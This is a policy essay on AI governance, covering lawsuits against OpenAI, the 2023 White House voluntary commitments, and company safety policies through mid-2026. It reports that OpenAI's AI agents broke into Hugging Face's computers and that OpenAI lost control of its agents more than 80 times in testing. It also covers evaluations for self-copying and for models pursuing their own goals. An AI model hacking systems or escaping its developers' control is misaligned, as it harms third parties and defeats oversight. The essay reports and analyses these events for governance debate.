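LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. LASST did not own the computers, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful business practices if they have lost money or property. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. LASST is seeking a court order against further break-ins,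 not damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

California's AB 316 (2025) bars a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. LASST's best evidence is that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. Its ignorance may help it answer the claim that it acted knowingly, but would look bad in a negligence case.

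California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided that difficulty by suing for public nuisance on 16 November. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety, so the state does not have to prove what a particular victim lost. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. This argument is close to the economists' case for liability.

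Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends to business products. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out one against an opioid maker. OpenAI's testing fits neither case well, because the people at risk were not using a product.

Bonta's second claim is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and testing. It resembles the FTC's cases over broken privacy promises and has the same drawback: a company can lower its legal risk by promising less.

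In *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation, which could make the penalty far larger. Even so, the court order and the surrender of profits are the stronger threats.

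The break-in resembles the small accidents in Weil's proposal, where the damage was limited but the same failure could have done far more. Both lawsuits ask a judge to prevent the next incident rather than award damages based on what might have happened. This raises the question, posed in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, of whether anyone can sue over an AI disaster before it happens. A judge who agreed to intervene would have to decide which safeguards OpenAI needs, which is the regulator's job that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

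OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) also includes his statement that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta had demanded documents in September and, according to his complaint, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted files. If OpenAI's first attempts to have the case dismissed fail, a judge can order it to hand over the rest.

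## The White House commitments of July 2023 and how far they were kept

Licensing, compulsory audits and new liability rules depended on lawmakers or judges. The Biden administration got promises from the companies much sooner. It met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. On 21 July those four companies, together with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, a step the White House called a "bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

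### Eight promises and the models they covered

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies promised to:

1. Test models by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, using their own staff and outside experts. The tests were to cover weapons, hacking, the control of physical equipment, self-copying and bias.
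2. Share information about risks with one another and with governments, and set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights (another name for parameters) from hackers and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limitations and the results of safety tests.
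7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Use advanced AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people understand the technology.

Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of the existing frontier, so the products people were using that summer were exempt from the promises on testing and reporting. The text also left open whether the frontier was fixed as of July 2023 or would move with each new release. If it moved, a company in second place could keep releasing models without the commitments ever requiring it to test them.

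This wording would have required almost nothing of most of the September group, because companies such as Adobe and Salesforce were not trying to outdo GPT-4. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which they signed, instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. But some of its other terms were softer. Red-teaming had to cover the listed dangers only "where relevant" to the model, and companies could limit what they shared to respect their contracts.

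Neither version named anyone to check on the companies or set a penalty for breaking a promise. In *Busy Week in AI* (2023), the law firm Proskauer pointed out that the commitments had no enforcement mechanism, and Fortune (2023) reported that the companies had promised outside oversight without saying who would do the auditing. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did with TRUSTe, but it would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "work toward" sharing information. The White House described the commitments as only a first step towards binding rules. The companies meant them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

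### The Frontier Model Forum

Within days, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. It was the kind of body the second commitment called for. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members use the Forum to share information about risks, and it publishes technical reports, partly to help companies carry out their voluntary commitments.

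Like the nuclear utilities behind INPO, the founders had a shared reputation to protect. But the White House commitments did not require any forum to inspect its members, as INPO does, or to penalise them. A small private group can discuss a newly discovered weakness without alerting criminals, but outsiders have to take the members' word that they are sharing anything important.

### The case for letting the companies go first

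Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the best-known defender of self-regulation that spring. He had also chaired a national commission on AI and security. In April, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the government's response would be "clumsy" because very few officials understood the technology. He wanted to let the industry "try to get its act together" first.

Schmidt went further on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 14 May, two days before Sam Altman asked the Senate to require licences for AI. Futurism quoted him as saying "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible." *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that he also thought early government rules were always too restrictive. He preferred an agreement among the leading companies not to race to the bottom.

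If every leading company agrees to the same tests, none of them loses customers to less careful competitors. A voluntary agreement can achieve this without a new law, provided the companies believe one another.

Flexibility was another good argument for voluntary commitments. The commitments described safety testing as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and Anthropic had told the NTIA much the same. A law passed in 2023 might have required tests that were useless a year later. With voluntary promises, companies could try different methods and drop the ones that failed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had long advocated this approach, which he called "soft law". It relies on industry standards and codes that can change quickly, backed by existing courts and agencies.

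The administration also moved quickly, going from its May meeting with the chief executives to a signed text in under three months while consulting twenty other governments. Binding rules would take longer, and the law firm DWT argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the promises provided some accountability in the meantime and might serve as a framework for later rules. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, who also saw the commitments as temporary, told Fox Business that this collaborative approach would protect consumers and keep American technology companies in the lead.

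Schmidt's claim about expertise was too strong. Outsiders had found serious faults in facial recognition software that its makers had missed or ignored, and a government can hire engineers. He also had doubts about his own solution. In undated remarks that MIT Sloan reported, he asked how anyone would get chief executives "driven by revenue" to "agree on anything". Seven companies did agree to the July commitments, which partly resolves his question. But the text set no minimum amount of testing, so a company in a hurry could do very little and still say it had complied.

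The case for the commitments as a stopgap depended on what followed them. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulations.

### What the critics wanted instead

In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Linda Griffin (2023), Mozilla's vice president of public policy, argued that companies had promised to behave well when the internet was new, and again with social media, but had ignored their own rules for decades. She expected them to break this "handshake agreement" too without a penalty or a watchdog.

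Griffin also objected that large companies had dominated the talks, while academics and campaign groups were largely missing. She wanted independent experts to validate the red-teaming, and wanted companies to explain in their reports what they were doing about each danger and whom to contact with concerns. She noted that the security promise concentrated on guarding secret models and did not explore the implications of open ones.

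The record of online privacy supports much of this, particularly the industry programmes that declined once Congress lost interest. But Griffin's history is selective. She praises American lawmakers of the 1990s for consulting widely and passing laws that led to a long period of growth. She doesn't name those laws, but the best known is Section 230, which gave companies more freedom, so her example is better evidence for wide consultation than for strict rules. Griffin also wanted "mission oriented corporations" to help write the rules, a description that fits Mozilla, which belongs to a non-profit foundation.

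The privacy group EPIC wanted Congress and regulators to set enforceable limits. In *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, agreed with the administration that voluntary commitments were "not enough when it comes to Big Tech".

Two academics attributed the vague wording to the companies' role in writing it. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew, for *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*, that the companies wanted to help write the test they would be graded on. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suspected that the text contained only what the companies were willing to accept. She also thought that the promises to study self-copying and tool use reflected hype about AI rather than "grounded thinking about actual risks".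 That criticism has held up poorly, at least on tools, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems.

Senator Mark Warner (2023) was more worried about what the commitments left out. In letters to all seven companies that August, he welcomed the promises and asked each company to extend them to its less capable models, which more people used and which could therefore produce the most frequent misuse. He also wanted promises aimed at particular abuses, such as sexual images of people made without their consent. His complaint was sensible, because the commitments exempted every product on sale. But extending every test to every small model would have been expensive and would have used up experts' time on models with little power to cause a disaster.

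The most practical suggestions came from Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*. Both worked at the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America. They gave the companies some credit for a reasonably detailed text and proposed three additions:

- Advocates and academics would help write the standards that turned each promise into a specific task. The July text left it to the companies to decide when to consult them.
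- Each task would have a target date, so that a watermark or a public report could not slip indefinitely behind the next product launch.
- Companies would publish interim reports and accept independent audits. Together with outside groups, they would also agree on consequences for a company that fell short.

Dates and progress reports would have been easy for the companies to provide. Consequences were much harder to arrange, and Morar and Trivedi did not say what they should be. Competition law also limits how far rivals can punish one another. Morar and Trivedi still wanted legislation, including a federal privacy law, and saw their additions as a complement to it.

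### How sixteen companies scored

The administration did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept their promises. Four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford later tried to do so using public documents (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the White House text, and scored all 16 signatories on each.

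A company got a point only if its own published documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers collected documents up to 31 December 2024, using an AI search tool to help find them, and ignored leaks and press reports. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

The researchers had to interpret many of the promises before scoring them. For example, the text says that companies will empower their trust and safety teams. A company earned a point if it identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two of the four researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. All four settled the rest by discussion. Two people giving out points at random would have agreed about half the time, so 76% suggests that careful readers often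 disagreed about what the companies had promised or what counted as keeping it.

The average score was 53%, although the abstract of the published version gives 54%. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 4 points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before it.

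| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Hardest indicator, and how many of the 16 companies met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Covering all the listed risks: 2 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | Giving governments non-public information: 2 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% | A programme to detect insider threats: 2, one by default |
| Rewarding outside reports | 2 | 34% | Bounties, contests or prizes: 4 |
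| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | Marking audio: 14, many by default |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Safety evaluations, and results of adversarial tests: 5 each |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | Empowering trust and safety teams: 2 |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI: 0 |

The 92% average for marking content is misleading. Half of the companies did not make models that produce pictures or sound, so Wang and colleagues automatically gave each of them the full four points. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Without those 32 automatic points, and three more that Palantir received automatically for another commitment, the overall average would fall to about 50%.

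The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself explains a small part of the gap, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two indicators on sharing information, worth two of the 30 points, or about 7 percentage points. The members were mostly large companies and all worked near the frontier, where safety testing was already more common. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%, but signing early mattered less than those averages suggest, since Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%.

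### One promise worked through

The promise to protect model weights had three indicators. A company had to show that it stored the weights securely, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it. Each indicator was worth one point, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google one each:

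(2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 48 = 8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

The other 11 companies earned nothing, which results in the 17% given in the paper's abstract. The 23% in the table comes from the detailed scores, where Palantir also gets all three points because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. That brings the total to 11 points out of 48 and leaves ten companies with zero.

The individual scoring decisions were fairly strict. OpenAI got the point for limiting access to its weights because it had described a service, AccessManager, that controls who can reach them. Anthropic missed that point because it described tools for managing access in its safety policy but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic was the only company to earn the point for an insider threat programme, which it mentioned in the same policy.

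A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights, and it had good reason not to publish details that could help thieves. But for each indicator, at least one company had disclosed something relevant, so the others could probably have said a little more without much danger. The promise also suited some signatories badly. Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, so protecting those weights matters only until they are released.

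### What the scores cannot settle

Companies may have kept promises without saying so, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything, and some information, such as warnings they gave to governments, may not have been theirs to release. These are weaker excuses for not publishing test results, because the companies had promised to publish them, along with their red-teaming procedures, for new models that the commitments covered. Only five companies had published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard.

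The scoring was also stricter than the commitments in places. Companies had promised either to offer bounties or prizes for reporting flaws, or to include AI in their existing bug bounty programmes. The researchers scored these as two separate indicators, so a company that kept its promise by doing one of them got only 50%. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one, so counting either as enough would raise the result for that commitment from 34% to 50%. The researchers also scored each company's flagship model whether or not it was powerful enough for the promises on testing and reporting to apply, and Inflection may never have been required to report under the July wording.

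Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got the point for outside red-teaming for taking part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, although the commitment called for testing before every major release of a covered model. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The 53% is therefore best read as a rough measure of how much the companies had disclosed. The differences between companies are more informative, since the same scorers assessed them all.

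It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. Proskauer noted at the time that they reflected existing safety practices. Daniel Marcous, the chief technology officer of the tax company april, told Fox Business that the market leaders' business customers already demanded most of the promised measures. OpenAI had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release, months before it promised the White House such testing. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models could do, but a company selling a model would tell its customers that anyway.

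To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed. King and Lenox had both for Responsible Care because chemical plants had to report their toxic releases, but there was no equivalent record for AI companies. Perhaps the best sign of an effect is the Frontier Model Forum, founded within days of a promise to join such a body, though its founders may well have been planning it already.

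Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write more precise commitments, tailor them to each company's business and require public evidence. A company might publish a report after six months on what it had done about each promise and what it had changed. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its promises to its actions. Other companies' accounts were less convincing. Meta counted public documents about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, and Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme without saying whether it covered the company's AI. In September 2024 the White House obtained separate promises against sexual images made or shared without consent, and this time it gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks to suit their platforms.

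## Companies' own safety policies, from September 2023 to 2026

At the White House, companies promised to test new models but did not commit to any particular response if a test found something dangerous. Two months later, Anthropic addressed this gap for its own models with the first safety policy, a company's published rules on which safeguards it will apply when its models reach given capabilities.

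### How Anthropic's first policy worked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 19 September 2023. Its structure was based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It covered only catastrophes, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the AI model. ARC Evals, later renamed METR, advised on the policy.

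Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at level 2. It could sometimes supply weapons information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to add much danger. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

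Before training a Level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure the parameters well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them, and that governments could do so only at significant expense. It could release the model only after world-class experts had attacked it for dozens of hours on each dangerous subject without success.

Abilities can grow during training, so Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. The tests were meant to set off a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model was expected to become dangerous. A model that fell just short of the warning level in one test would therefore be tested again before it reached the dangerous level, because its effective compute would have grown only fourfold.

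If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to stop training. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. It also ruled out the excuse that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, since that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

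Anthropic's policy was still self-regulation, because the company ran the tests and judged the results itself. Its board could approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. But the text was specific enough for outsiders to notice when Anthropic changed it.

### Bletchley, OpenAI's framework and Seoul

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that did. The government had asked about a broad range of topics, from security to watermarks, and much of what the companies sent described things they already did. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* repeated that its system "implicitly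 requires" a temporary pause if safety work falls behind. OpenAI was still drafting its own rules.

OpenAI published those rules, the Preparedness Framework, that December. It rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards, and would stop developing one that remained critical. OpenAI's leaders made the decisions after recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board could overrule them. Anthropic's policy did not cover persuasion, but both companies graded their own models.

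At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company chose for itself.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more companies signed later and that twelve have published policies. The French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed in Seoul, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that neither had published a policy by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The only consequence for them was poor grades in the index.

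### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, and takes him back

To keep a promise to pause, a board may have to overrule a chief executive who wants to launch. On paper, OpenAI's board was unusually well placed to do this. It ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission of making AI benefit humanity. Investors, including Microsoft, had no vote, so the board could dismiss the chief executive without consulting them.

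Four of OpenAI's six directors (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave almost no details. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who now regretted his vote. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the directors had refused to take Altman back, they might have been left running a company with hardly any staff. Late on Tuesday they agreed to his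 return, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that they had joined OpenAI's board hopeful about the company's structure, but now believed that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They called on governments to regulate. They also wrote that senior staff had accused Altman of creating a culture of lying.

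Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the new board, rejected this account in the same magazine. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, but concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal.

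The review addresses a different question from the one Toner and McCauley raised. Even if Altman did not deserve dismissal, it may still be true that a board with every legal power could not make its decision last a week. The crisis is weaker evidence about safety, because the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model. A board that had explained itself better and learned beforehand what the staff would do might have held out longer, but Microsoft would still have supplied the computing and the employees could still have left.

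### The promise to pause, version by version

Anthropic first rewrote its policy in October 2024. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards but added a footnote about rivals. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) includes that footnote and an explicit promise to pause training. The third version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ended that promise.

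| Version | Wording on pausing | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety work falls behind | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards are in place | Anthropic might lower its safeguards |
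| 2.2, May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", of the strictest safeguards | Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic could use the footnote only if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Even with these conditions, the footnote let Anthropic use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, which it had ruled out a year earlier, in 2023.

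Some other changes had little to do with rivals. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists the ways it fell short in the first year. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, Anthropic did not design the tests to provide the sixfold margin, because the available methods could not measure it with confidence. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed margin and extended the interval from three months to six.

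In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each level before building models at the one below. On 14 May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not call for protection against such people. That may be right, but a company that sets its own safety standards can also loosen them just before it has to meet them.

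Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company keeps its existing level 3 protections. At higher levels, the old policy would have required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by powerful governments, but the new one only recommends this for the industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation that originally worried people.

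The new policy also adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, covering some models that only its own staff use. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, consider these reports a real improvement, although they rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

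OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a separate change that made testing for political disinformation optional.

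### The review of July 2026

In July 2026 the public radio programme *Here & Now* reported that the new edition of the AI Safety Index had found companies retreating from their promises (WBUR, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter, publishes the index about twice a year.

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey, which five answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the six areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

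| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

According to the review, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined all the companies' policies. Another complained that OpenAI's leaders could still override the Safety Advisory Group.

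The scores look more precise than they are. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute does not publish their individual grades. Two of the ten indicators on sharing information are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so they partly measure cooperation with the institute's own research and campaigns. The institute also could not check what companies said about themselves.

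The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new policies, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents support it. But it covers only one kind of promise, and the review did not count how many promises had weakened or strengthened overall. While the promises to pause weakened, Google extended its policy to cover manipulation and models used only by its own staff, and Meta described its risks in more detail. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

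### Was competition the reason?

Anthropic says that it was, at least in part. In version 3.0, it argues that the danger to the public depends on what all the developers do. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The same article recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became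 inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate safety rules that reduced their returns.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had argued for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One angry critic wrote in a comment on the LessWrong version that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

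Another reason for the change was that the old policy gave companies a motive not to admit crossing a threshold, since admitting it meant they had to take on expensive safeguards or even stop. The timing suggests that this was becoming a practical problem. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing a junior researcher's job, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and made the detailed case a recommendation instead of a duty.

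Williams and Freund were alarmed at first by Anthropic's choice in 2026 but came to accept it. They had always thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That view is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal to the critics of self-regulation. As Williams and Freund acknowledge, a company that had promised to pause and then released a model without the safeguards would attract much more attention than one that admitted in a report that the risk was high. They thought that if competition was the problem, Anthropic ought by its own logic to push harder for regulation.

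The leading companies began to ask for a collective solution. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development. OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind also supported having that option. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three made a pause conditional on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify.

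### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

Within weeks OpenAI did stop some of its work without waiting for anyone else. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI said it did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Preparedness Framework's critical level for hacking. During the pause, it tested and tightened the isolation of its research computers and extended its monitoring.

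OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller runs continued. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were expected to go public soon, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to keep going.

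OpenAI's pause rules out the strongest version of the competition argument, that no company will slow down unless its rivals do. It also shows that a policy's wording is a poor guide to what a company will do. In 2025 OpenAI gave itself more room to relax its rules, yet it later paused, while Anthropic, which had once made the firmest promise, did not. OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the time of the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

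Companies also compete for researchers, and that can favour caution. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people had already gone. Fear of further departures may have helped persuade managers to pause in 2026, three years after the threat of a walkout forced OpenAI's board to back down.

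But the pause followed a failure of control that outsiders already knew about, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume. Helen Toner welcomed the August decision and argued that the length of a delay matters less than whether a company takes enough time to meet a reasonable standard. Freedman expected that whether a company takes that time would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's behaviour from inside the company.

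OpenAI's pause in training models meant for release lasted only two weeks. The best open-weight models were months behind, so OpenAI risked losing some ground to Anthropic and Google but very little to anyone else. No leading company has yet paused on its own for close to the six months that the pause letter requested in 2023.

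## Which of the 2023 proposals became law, 2024 to mid-2026

When Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their safety policies in the spring of 2025, no American law required them to have such policies. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union's rules go somewhat further. None of these laws includes Altman's proposal that developers be required to get permission before training or releasing a model.

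### Biden's order and its threshold

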